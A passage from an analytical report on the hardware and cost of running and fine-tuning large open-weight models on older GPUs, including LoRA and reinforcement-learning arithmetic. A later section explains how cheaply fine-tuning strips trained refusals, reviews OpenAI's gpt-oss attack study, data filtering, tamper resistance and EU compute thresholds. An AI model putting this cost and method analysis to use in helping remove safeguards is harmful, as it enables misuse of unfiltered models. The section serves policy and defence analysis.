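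The delay seems to be weeks or months. AMD's engineers needed about a month to make V4 Pro fast on their own chip. About three months after DeepSeek released V4-Flash, AppMana said it had validated its conversion of the model. A port to the V100 would probably take longer, since the chip lacks BF16 and has fewer developers working on it. If one specialist needed three months, the labour might cost tens of thousands of dollars, which is a lot for a hobbyist but little for anyone who owns hundreds of cards.

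Testing is a large part of the work, because a faulty kernel can run without crashing. V4 Pro's layers are 7,168 numbers wide, but one kernel in NVIDIA's own serving engine, TensorRT-LLM, supported only a width of 4,096. Shan and colleagues found that NVIDIA's engineers had removed the check that reported the mismatch instead of fixing the kernel. For more than a week, the engine produced invalid text when it ran V4 Pro with default settings. A lone developer with an old card is even more likely to miss such a bug.

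AI coding tools could reduce the work of porting a model to an unsupported chip, but nobody seems to have measured how much time they save on a V100 or P40. NVIDIA now offers a service that gives coding agents access to current CUDA documentation and examples. The agents in *QDA* designed quantization recipes, which is a related but much narrower task than porting a model.

### Electricity and breakdowns

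Old chips also use more electricity for the same work. When a chip serves one user at a time, a useful measure is the energy it needs to read a gigabyte from memory. Dividing the chip's maximum power by its memory bandwidth gives a rough estimate.

| Chip | Maximum power | Memory bandwidth | Energy per GB read |
|---|---|---|---|
| P40 | 250 W | 346 GB/s | 0.72 joules |
| V100 | 300 W | 900 GB/s | 0.33 joules |
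| A100 | 400 W | 2,039 GB/s | 0.20 joules |
| H100 | 700 W | 3,350 GB/s | 0.21 joules |
| B200 | 1,000 W | 8,000 GB/s | 0.13 joules |

By this measure the V100 uses 2.7 times as much energy as the B200, and the P40 almost six times as much. The A100 is about as efficient as the H100. The V100 does much worse on large batches, where arithmetic speed is the limit. Its peak 16-bit speed per watt is less than a fifth of the B200's, and it does not support FP4.

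The cost of electricity for a million tokens is

cost = kilowatts × price per kilowatt-hour × 278 ÷ tokens per second

where 278 is the number of hours it takes to generate a million tokens at one token a second. Suppose a machine with four V100s draws 1.5 kilowatts and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 40 to 180 tokens a second, the 122-billion-parameter model would cost between about $0.46 and $2.10 per million tokens. Running the machine nonstop for a year would cost about $2,600.

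Large services with new chips pay much less for electricity per token. Shan and colleagues measured nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt, including the data centre's overhead, for V4 Pro on B200s. That is about 2 joules per token, or 11 cents per million tokens at the same electricity price, though the cost per generated token would be higher if the count includes prompt tokens. The rate on launch day was 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt, so better software alone cut the electricity per token by about 40% in six weeks. V100 owners whose software is frozen don't get such gains.

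Breakdowns matter more to the owner of a large fleet than to a hobbyist. If 5% of cards failed each year, a hobbyist's four V100s would have an 81% chance of all lasting the year, and if one did fail, a used replacement would get the machine running again. An owner of 10,000 would lose about 500 in the first year and would have to keep finding second-hand cards or accept a fleet of about 7,700 after five years. The real failure rate could be higher for cards this old, especially if they have mostly run under heavy load.

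## Fine-tuning a 671-billion-parameter model on an A100 cluster

Fine-tuning continues a downloaded model's training, for example on a specialist subject or a company's own programming tools. This changes the model's weights, while running the model only requires reading them. Fine-tuning also takes more memory than running the model, and the chips have to exchange more data.

Fine-tuning DeepSeek R1 on 80 GB A100s is a good test case. The model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and the A100 supports BF16, the usual format for training. The owner can use full-parameter fine-tuning, which updates every weight, or LoRA, which freezes the weights and trains small matrices added to them. With either method, the model can learn from finished examples or through reinforcement learning, in which it generates answers and a program scores them.

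### Sixteen bytes for every weight

A training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of text and predicts each next token. A backward pass then works back through the layers from the prediction errors, computing a gradient for each weight that indicates in which direction and how strongly to change the weight. The optimizer then updates the weights. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. It also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weight, because BF16 rounds away changes smaller than about 0.2% of the weight's value, and fine-tuning changes are usually smaller than that.

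bytes per parameter = 2 (weight) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (32-bit copy) + 4 + 4 (running averages) = 16

R1 therefore needs 10.7 TB, eight times the size of its BF16 weights. That would fill slightly more than 134 A100s with 80 GB of memory each.

The backward pass also needs the activations from the forward pass. Training programs usually save memory by storing only the input to each layer and recomputing the rest. Each of R1's 61 layers takes an input of 7,168 numbers per token, so the stored inputs still take up 875 KB per token, or 29 GB for a text of 32,768 tokens.

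*Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale* (Jiang, 2026) puts the minimum for full-parameter training of Kimi K2 Thinking at 256 A100s, including this extra memory, with texts of about 4,000 tokens. Jiang maintains veRL, a widely used program for reinforcement learning. Kimi K2 Thinking has 1.04 trillion parameters, so the 16-byte rule alone gives 208 A100s. If the 256-A100 requirement scales with parameter count, R1 would need about 165.

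### Dividing the work between servers

Sharding divides the weights, gradients and optimizer state among all the chips. In the most common form, each chip processes different texts, copies each layer's weights from the other chips just before using them, and then discards those copies.

This method needs fast links between servers. In every step, each server receives nearly the whole model twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, and then exchanges gradient data about the size of one copy of the model, for a total of about 4 TB. A data-centre A100 server typically has network connections with a combined speed of 200 GB a second, so the exchange takes about 20 seconds. For a batch of a million tokens, 136 A100s running at 30% of their peak would need about 17 seconds for the arithmetic, which can partly overlap with the exchange. Over ordinary 10-gigabit Ethernet, the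 exchange would take almost an hour.

Pipeline parallelism puts less load on the network because the weights stay where they are. Each of R1's 58 expert layers has about 11.5 billion parameters and needs 184 GB during training. A server with eight A100s can hold three of these layers, so the whole model fits on 20 servers, or 160 A100s, with almost 90 GB free on most of them. Each token then sends only about 14 KB to the next server in the forward pass and 14 KB back in the backward pass. Even 10-gigabit Ethernet could carry the data for a million tokens in one direction in about 12 seconds. Servers at the end of the pipeline lose some time waiting for the first texts to arrive, but an owner of old servers without a fast network could still train this way.

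### Using fewer chips

The optimizer state accounts for 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter, and the training program uses it only once per step. Offloading moves it to the servers' ordinary memory, which leaves 2.7 TB on the GPUs. Five servers with a total of 40 A100s could hold that, if each server had about 1.6 TB of ordinary memory for the optimizer state and some more for other work.

Offloading adds perhaps 12 to 22 seconds to each training step, compared with about a minute of arithmetic for a batch of a million tokens on 40 A100s. Moving the gradients out and the new weights back over 40 links of 32 GB a second takes about two seconds, and updating the weights on the CPUs takes perhaps 10 to 20.

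Applied Compute offloads even more when it trains Kimi K3. It keeps only the BF16 weights on the GPUs and moves the gradient buffer to CPU memory along with the optimizer state. It also streams data through memory in pieces instead of holding it all at once. Together, these streaming techniques reduced the number of GPUs needed for each copy of the model by about 40%.

An 8-bit optimizer stores each of Adam's running averages in one byte instead of four, with a scale factor for each small block of values. This reduces the total from 16 bytes per parameter to about 10. The next table compares the options, including LoRA, but leaves out activations and the LoRA matrices.

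| Method | Bytes per parameter on the GPUs | GPU memory | A100s (80 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter | 16 | 10.7 TB | 135 |
| Full-parameter, 8-bit optimizer | 10 | 6.7 TB | 84 |
| Full-parameter, optimizer state offloaded | 4 | 2.7 TB | 34 |
| LoRA, 16-bit weights | 2 | 1.34 TB | 17 |
| LoRA, 4-bit weights | about 0.5 | about 0.34 TB | 5 |

### How long the arithmetic takes

Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token, 2 in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. For R1 and a billion tokens:

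6 × 37 billion × 1 billion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

An A100 running at 30% of its 16-bit peak performs about 94 trillion operations a second, so a fine-tuning run of about 2.2 × 10^20 operations takes about 660 A100-hours. A cluster of 160 A100s could finish it in about four hours. The 30% is an assumption, and badly tuned mixture-of-experts training can be much slower, because some experts receive more tokens than others and the remaining chips have to wait for the chips running those experts.

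DeepSeek's paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a supervised dataset of about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. DeepSeek trained on data of this kind for two to three passes. The same training would take 5,700 to 8,500 A100-hours, or about one and a half to two days on 160 chips.

A small company can afford to rent that much time, but finding 160 A100s in one place is harder. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a figure from the developers of DeepScaleR, a small model, of about $4,500 for 3,800 A100-hours, or $1.18 an hour. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, implies a price of about $2 an hour. At those rates, DeepSeek's supervised stage would cost roughly $7,000 to $17,000 on A100s.

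### How LoRA works

LoRA leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *A* and *B*:

output = *Wx* + (α ÷ *r*) × *B*(*Ax*)

The rank *r* is the number of rows in *A* and columns in *B*, and α is a fixed scaling factor. *B* usually starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. The optimizer then changes only *A* and *B*, which together are called an adapter.

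A typical expert matrix in R1 measures 7,168 by 2,048 and contains 14.7 million weights. A rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × (7,168 + 2,048) = 73,728 parameters, about 0.5% as many. Rank-8 adapters for every expert in the model contain about 3.3 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, training them takes 53 GB of memory, whereas full-parameter training takes 10.7 TB. Rank-32 adapters would take 210 GB for every expert, but only about 3 GB for the attention layers alone.

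An owner needs 17 A100s just to hold R1's weights in BF16, and in practice probably 24. HPC-AI Tech's *Shocking Release! DeepSeek 671B Fine-Tuning Guide Revealed* (2025) gives a recipe for 24 H100s, with rank 8, which the company says is almost a tenth of the hardware needed before. The recipe's settings don't require FP8, and 24 A100s have as much memory as 24 H100s, so the recipe should fit on them too. However, the example command limits each text to 256 tokens, and longer texts would need more memory.

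With weight-only quantization to 4 bits, R1 fits on one server with eight A100s and leaves about 300 GB for adapters and activations. LoRA on 4-bit weights has already worked on smaller models. LLaMA-Factory's *Unified Efficient Fine-Tuning of 100+ LLMs* lists support from March 2024 for training a 70-billion-parameter model on two 24 GB GPUs.

Larger models can still be hard to fine-tune. Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes an attempt to train a BF16 adapter for a 4-bit, 744-billion-parameter model so that it could play Super Mario Bros. At first the 4-bit weights did not fit in the available memory, and the company also had to fix problems with loading the model across several chips.

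LoRA also reduces the arithmetic somewhat. The backward pass still has to carry the errors through the frozen weights, but it doesn't compute gradients for them. Training therefore takes about 4 FLOP per active parameter instead of 6, or 440 A100-hours per billion tokens.

### When LoRA matches full training

An adapter has fewer numbers to change than the full model, so it can learn less. This limit matters more when the training contains more new information. In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens and receive little more than "right" or "wrong" for them. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, learned from 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers. Even if every answer carried a full bit of information, an adapter with billions of parameters would have ample room for it. The 4.3 billion tokens of supervised examples contain far more information,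 so LoRA is more likely to fall short when the owner wants to teach a model many new facts.

Mind Lab, a company that develops tools for LoRA training, similarly argues that LoRA can match full-parameter training in reinforcement learning if the model is large and sparse enough and the work stays within one domain, according to KrASIA's *Mind Lab puts continual learning to the test with Macaron-V1*. In December 2025, Mind Lab used LoRA to train Kimi K2 on 64 H800s and reportedly came close to full-parameter results with about 10% of the resources.

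That is the most direct evidence for a model of this size, and it comes from a company with an interest in LoRA. Other results show that LoRA improves very large models but don't compare it with full training. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that LoRA reinforcement learning raised K3's score on the mathematics competition AIME 2024 from 13 of 30 problems to 23. The test cut answers off at 4,096 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong, so some of the gain may come from shorter answers rather than better mathematics.

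Jiang, who also works with Mind Lab, makes a more practical case for LoRA. People with a limited number of chips often have to choose between using LoRA on a very large model and training all the parameters of a smaller one. A small change to the much stronger model can give the better result, even if LoRA falls somewhat short of full training on the same model.

### Reinforcement learning, step by step

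In reinforcement learning, a serving program such as SGLang generates several answers, called rollouts, to each question. A scoring program then checks them, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running the model's code against tests. The training program raises the probability of the tokens in good answers and lowers the probability of those in bad ones. It then sends the new weights to the serving program, and the loop starts again.

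DeepSeek used a method called GRPO, which judges each answer against others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

For R1-Zero, each group had 16 answers. Suppose four are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so the questions must be neither too easy nor too hard. Two further terms keep the model from changing too quickly: one limits the effect of any single update, and the other penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

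The reference copy of R1 takes up another 1.34 TB in BF16. With LoRA, the training program doesn't need this second copy, because it can switch off the adapter to get the reference model's predictions.

LoRA also makes it easier to update the serving program. If the A100s generate rollouts in INT8, the owner has to convert all 671 billion weights again after each full-parameter update. With LoRA, the low-bit weights stay as they are. In the K3 run, the serving program kept its 4-bit weights throughout, received only the new BF16 adapters after each step and added their effect during generation. Jiang notes that computing the adapters separately can slow generation. Merging them into the weights avoids this, but then all the weights have to be transferred again, and the merge loses some precision.

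In MoE models, small rounding differences between the serving and training programs can also make the two programs choose different experts for the same token. Jiang gives the example of a token for which two experts score 0.501 and 0.499 in one program but 0.498 and 0.502 in the other program. The training program then updates a different path through the model from the one that produced the answer. One remedy is to record the chosen experts during generation and reuse them in training. An A100 owner would probably need to do this, since INT8 rollouts and BF16 updates differ more than two BF16 programs do.

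### What a reinforcement-learning run costs on A100s

Suppose the owner wants two million rollouts with an average of 8,000 tokens, or 16 billion tokens in total. Meituan's block-wise INT8 version of R1 generated 139 tokens a second per A100, which was 4,450 tokens a second over 32 chips. At that speed:

- Generating the rollouts takes 16 billion ÷ 139 ÷ 3,600, or about 32,000 A100-hours.
- Updating all the weights takes 16 × 660, or about 10,500 A100-hours.

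A cluster of 256 A100s could finish in about a week if it divided the work well. Renting the chips would cost roughly $50,000 to $85,000. Someone who already owns them would pay about $3,400 for the electricity the chips themselves use, at 400 watts each and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Three quarters of the time goes to generating text. Scattered old servers suit this work, because each copy of the model can answer its own questions and needs the network only to receive new weights and return finished answers. Because generation takes most of the time, LoRA lowers the total by only 8%, by cutting the updates to about 7,000 GPU-hours. Its main benefit is a much smaller minimum cluster. Mind Lab's 10% probably also refers to the number of GPUs, since Jiang's slides link to the company's account of the work under a title that mentions "10% GPUs".

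Longer answers reduce overall generation speed, because fewer of them fit in the KV cache at once. If this halved the speed, the rollouts in the example would take 64,000 A100-hours. DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 late in training. At 15 tokens a second, an answer at the new limit takes 73 minutes, and other chips may have to wait for it. Developers can reduce this waiting by pausing very long answers and continuing them in the next step.

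Longer texts also need more memory during the update. *Earl* (2025), a paper on a system for training agents, estimates that one training batch of Llama 3.1 70B needs about 97 GB with a context of 4,000 tokens and 354 GB with 8,000. The estimate grows faster than the context length, probably because it includes a score for every pair of tokens. Modern attention kernels avoid storing those scores, so actual memory use can grow more slowly.

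Better scoring can shorten training more than faster chips can. *DEEPRUBRIC* gives its agents more detailed feedback on each answer, and training took 140 steps, compared with 1,900 for an earlier system. The reinforcement learning took 750 GPU-hours, or about four days on a server with eight A100s.

### Published runs and the chips they used

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s for 198 hours and R1 on the same number for about 80 hours. Including 5,000 GPU-hours to prepare the supervised data, the company counts 147,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. This doesn't include the cost of training V3, the model DeepSeek started from.

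An H800 has about 3.2 times the A100's 16-bit arithmetic speed and 1.6 times its memory bandwidth. If the A100 were slower by a factor between those two, DeepSeek's work would take 240,000 to 470,000 A100-hours, or 20 to 38 days on 512 chips. That is slow for a company racing its competitors, but manageable for someone with one project. DeepSeek used A100s only for preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model.

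Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* describes the later run that is closest to R1 in size. The company trained GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, on programming tasks of up to 131,000 tokens. It used 28 H200 servers, and each step of 256 rollouts took less than five minutes. If every server had eight chips, 1,000 steps would take at most about 19,000 H200-hours.

LoRA can greatly reduce the number of chips needed for training. LMSYS used it to train K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on 64 GB300s in 12 hours. The trainer and the serving program ran alternately on the same chips because they did not fit in memory together. The model generated at most 16 million tokens in 60 steps, or less than 6 per second per chip, so most of the time must have gone to loading, waiting and other overhead. Sixteen A100s running R1 at Meituan's speed would generate as many tokens in about two hours.

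xyzlabs reports in *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models* that SphereLab has used its program Orbit to run reinforcement learning on Kimi K2.6 and both DeepSeek V4 models. SphereLab says this training needs only one server with eight B200s, even for models with a trillion parameters. Such a server has slightly more memory than two A100 servers, and R1 needs much less memory than K2.6, so the same approach might work for R1 on one or two A100 servers. Nobody seems to have published a test of this.

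Someone without chips can also pay a company to handle the whole process. *MinT* (Cao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes Mind Lab's managed service for training and serving LoRA adapters. The customer chooses the data and the scoring, and Mind Lab runs the hardware. Jiang lists Kimi K2 among the models the service has handled.

### Two gaming cards and a lot of memory

Expert offloading makes it possible to fine-tune a large model, as well as run it, with only a few GPUs. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* describes LoRA training of DeepSeek V3, which is the same size as R1, on two 48 GB RTX 4090s and a recent Xeon processor that supports AMX. The model takes up about 70 GB of GPU memory and 1.2 to 1.3 TB of system memory.

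This machine trained on 40 tokens a second, or about 3.5 million a day. At that speed, training on 20,000 examples of 512 tokens each would take three days, and one pass through DeepSeek's supervised data would take more than three years. In theory, a server with eight A100s at 30% of peak could train on about 5,000 tokens a second. The gaming cards are useful for giving a model a new style or some specialist knowledge, but too slow for large-scale training.

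Small datasets can still improve the model's accuracy. After LoRA training on a set of medical questions from Africa, V3's accuracy on the multiple-choice part rose from 58% to 79%. The developers tested mostly single datasets of at most 20,000 examples and present the results as a sign that the system works, so the results do not show how well the method performs in general.

### Whether anyone has done this on Ampere

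The table lists the chips used for models of at least 671 billion parameters. RL stands for reinforcement learning, and a dash means no figure is available.

| Source | Model | Method | Chips | Generation | Time or speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | R1-Zero and R1, 671 billion | Full-parameter RL | 512 H800s | Hopper | 278 hours |
| HPC-AI Tech | DeepSeek V3 and R1, 671 billion | LoRA | 24 H100s | Hopper | – |
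| KrASIA | Kimi K2, 1 trillion | LoRA RL | 64 H800s | Hopper | – |
| Prime Intellect | GLM-5, 744 billion | RL | 28 H200 servers | Hopper | Under 5 minutes a step |
| LMSYS | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | LoRA RL | 64 GB300s | Blackwell | 12 hours |
| xyzlabs | Kimi K2.6 and others | Adapter RL | 8 B200s (claimed) | Blackwell | – |
| KVCache-AI | DeepSeek V3, 671 billion | LoRA | 2 RTX 4090s and a Xeon | Ada | 40 tokens a second |
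| Jiang | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1.04 trillion | Full-parameter RL | 288 A100s | Ampere | Requirement only |

Only Jiang's figure is for Ampere chips, and it is a stated minimum rather than a completed run: 256 A100s for training and another 32 for rollouts. The finished runs on A100s, including DeepScaleR and *DEEPRUBRIC*, are much smaller.

Software is part of the reason. For DeepSeek V4, LMSYS lists reinforcement-learning support on Hopper and Blackwell, but not on Ampere, and tested it on 32 GB300s. Reinforcement learning on R1 is easier because A100s can already generate its rollouts in INT8 and update its weights in BF16. The main obstacle for R1 is probably that anyone with hundreds of data-centre GPUs and a reason to train such a model would rather use newer ones.

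The lack of a published A100 run is also weak evidence that none has taken place. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) examined the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. For more than 40% of them, they found nothing to indicate which chips the developers had used for training. Someone who fine-tunes a model for private use doesn't have to publish anything.

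## What hardware the removal of safeguards needs

A model's safeguards are its trained refusals and the outside filters meant to stop harmful use. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals with very little computing power compared with the training runs in the previous section. Teaching a model a dangerous skill it lacks takes far more computing power, and OpenAI got only modest gains when it tried this on its own open model.

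### Why refusals are cheap to remove

Companies that sell access to a model usually run filters on their servers to check prompts and answers for signs of misuse. These filters are programs separate from the weights, so someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home has no filters to remove.

Trained refusals are in the model's weights, but the developer adds them in a short stage near the end of training, after the model has acquired most of its knowledge from trillions of tokens of text. This stage changes when the model answers, while most of what it knows stays in the weights. Removing the refusals means changing one kind of behaviour, which takes far less training than building up knowledge or a skill.

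The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 post *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that removing safeguards is cheap and takes minutes even for models trained to resist it.

Even a full hour of training on eight A100s, at 30% of their peak speed, uses about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a millionth of the computation used to train Kimi K2. The main hardware requirement is therefore enough memory to hold the model during training, which with LoRA is not much more than the memory needed to run it. Someone who can run a large model on old chips can probably also remove its refusals.

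One person can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified weights, and everyone else then needs only the hardware to run them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company studied how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the attacker had good training software, machine learning expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time, but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch.

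The researchers first trained a version that almost never refused. Its scores on general tests such as GPQA stayed about the same, which supports the view that refusals are separate from ability. They then used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it material that experts had helped prepare. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking-competition puzzles in a command-line terminal.

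The model's scores rose substantially on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's internal tests and lower on the others. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

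The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The model never completed a whole attack on a simulated network without hints. Removing refusals didn't help because the original model had not refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on general skills of this kind.

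More computing power at the time of use did not close the gap either. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, a model at that level can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

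OpenAI stood to benefit from a result that allowed it to release the model, and nobody outside the company has its training software. The researchers list reasons why they may have underestimated the danger, including small training sets and simple tools. But few attackers could match OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team.

The assumed budget is large for a hobbyist, but old chips could supply the computing power. At $2 an hour, a million dollars buys 500,000 A100-hours, enough to run 256 A100s for 81 days. Someone who already owned that many chips would pay only for electricity and staff. People who can prepare good training material are harder to find than chips, and the researchers note that some of their material required more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

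The study gives little evidence about how dangerous the open models of late 2026 could become, because they start from a much higher level than gpt-oss did. In cybersecurity, the UK institute found them only four to seven months behind closed models, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. As published models improve, an attacker has less to teach them, because the developer has already paid for that expensive training. The attacker then only has to remove the refusals, which is cheap.

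### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers can make removing a model's refusals less useful by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. A model without refusals still can't explain what it never learned, so an attacker has to teach it the missing knowledge.

How much filtering the training data helps depends on how thoroughly the developer does it. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's training data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability and no such reduction, and found no substantial difference in their ability in biology.

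*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by the UK institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, tested stricter filtering. The researchers removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models scored close to random guessing on tests of knowledge about such weapons but kept their general abilities. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* summarizes these results.

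The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the kind of material the filter had removed. The models still scored well below the unfiltered model. The UK institute says filtering is more than ten times as effective against such fine-tuning as defences that developers add after training.

That attack used little hardware, though. It needed 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 37 A100-hours, by the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A server with eight A100s could do it in under five hours, for roughly $75 in rent. Filtering therefore raised the time needed on one old server from minutes to more than a few hours, but the result doesn't show how much more. A larger model would also need more computation for the same number of tokens.

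Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that the model finds through a search tool, whatever data it was trained on. None of the defences tested in *Deep Ignorance* withstood fine-tuning combined with access to such information.

Moonshot AI has applied filtering to a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related material from mid-training and reinforcement learning, two stages that follow the main pretraining. In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

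The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the hacking ability in place. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, and nobody had independently verified the results. K3.1 Pro starts from K3 and keeps much of what K3 had learned. Finding and repairing a flaw also takes largely the same skills as exploiting it, so Moonshot could remove only part of the hacking ability while keeping general programming ability.

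To restore the missing nine and a half points, an attacker would need suitable practice tasks and enough chips to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model on them, in addition to removing refusals. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the cost.

### Training a model to resist changes

Another defence is tamper-resistant training, in which the developer trains the model so that later fine-tuning towards harmful behaviour fails or takes much longer. If it worked well, an attacker would need more hardware, and the developer could still include useful knowledge in the model.

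So far, this training has not worked well. The UK institute's estimate of minutes applies to models that developers had trained this way. A later study, *TamperBench*, tested the safety of open models under many kinds of modification. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Saad Hossain, who led the study, says that current defences don't yet seem strong enough to guarantee that a model stays safe once others can modify it.

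Attackers have an advantage because they can try many methods on their own copy, and the developer can't change the defence after publishing the weights. A defence that withstands the attacks known today may therefore fail against next year's, when the old weights will still be available.

### High refusal rates on a model anyone can modify

Developers also train their open models to refuse more often. In Mistral's own tests, Large 4 refused an average of 96.6% of malicious cyber requests from three public test sets, compared with 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

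These refusal rates describe the model as published. They help a company that deploys it unchanged estimate how often ordinary users could get harmful help. They don't measure how much fine-tuning it would take to remove the refusals, which may be as easy to remove from a model with a 97% refusal rate as from one with a 51% rate.

Even an unmodified model can refuse less in practice than its score suggests. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American government testers found K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. One likely reason is that the test prompts in Mistral's comparison are openly malicious, while an agent's task can look like ordinary security work.

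*Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports Mistral's warning that the protections on its API, the service through which customers use the hosted model, do not automatically come with the weights. Anyone who hosts the model has to add their own. A hospital or bank has good reason to do so, but someone who wants to misuse the model does not. Mistral also adjusts its protections in response to live monitoring, which it can't do for a copy on someone else's server.

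News.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral acknowledges the model could make real attacks easier. Mistral offered a preview through its API on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. Releasing a model in stages like this lets a developer watch for misuse before the weights are public.

### Why compute thresholds miss these changes

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it was trained. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 assume such a change when

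compute for the modification > ⅓ × compute for training the original model

The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave this rule in April 2026 and described cases above the limit as exceptional. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other models.

Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so its limit would be about 10²⁴ FLOP. The table compares that limit with the examples above, again assuming that A100s run at 30% of their peak.

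| Work | Compute | Share of K2's limit |
|---|---|---|
| One hour on eight A100s | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 0.0003% |
| Fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.001% |
| $1 million of A100 time at $2 an hour | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 17% |

Eight A100s would need about 42 years to reach the limit. Ten thousand could reach it in under two weeks, so the rule does cover very large projects on old chips. It doesn't cover the removal of refusals, which takes several hundred thousand times less compute than the limit, and it also wouldn't cover a million-dollar attempt to add dangerous skills.

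Lowering the limit enough to catch the removal of refusals would also cover a great many harmless projects, because training a model on a company's documents or programming tools often takes more computation than the removal does. Regulators would still have to work out which projects mattered, since the amount of training is a poor guide to whether a model still refuses, even if it is a reasonable guide to how much the model might have learned.

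WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls the one-third figure an "indicative criterion", so the Commission might still treat a smaller change as significant if it clearly raised systemic risk. The FAQ's wording suggests that it would not. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that became the provider of a modified systemic-risk model would have to meet all the duties for such models and notify the Commission. Those duties are designed for organizations that put models on the market, and a person modifying a private copy is unlikely to notify anyone.

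Regulators could instead assess what a model can do. They would have to do this before its weights are released, because nobody can recall an open model afterwards (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). The UK institute recommends that auditors with full access fine-tune the model as an attacker would and measure the result, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. An audit goes out of date as attackers find better methods and training material, so a model that narrowly passes may not stay below the danger level for long.

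## How many AI agents an untracked fleet could run

Someone who has modified an open-weight model on one server can copy it to every other server they own. The number of copies that can work at once depends on how many chips are available and how much of their capacity each agent uses.

A concurrent agent is one model instance working on a task with tools, counted while the task is running, even if it is waiting for a tool to finish. An untracked fleet is a set of chips that no register, regulator or public database links to an operator. Its size in agents is

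agents = chips shipped × share still working × share outside known operators × share in usable servers × tokens a second per chip ÷ tokens a second per agent

Sales estimates for the first term are fairly good, and published tests give some guidance on the last two. The three shares in the middle are mostly guesswork.

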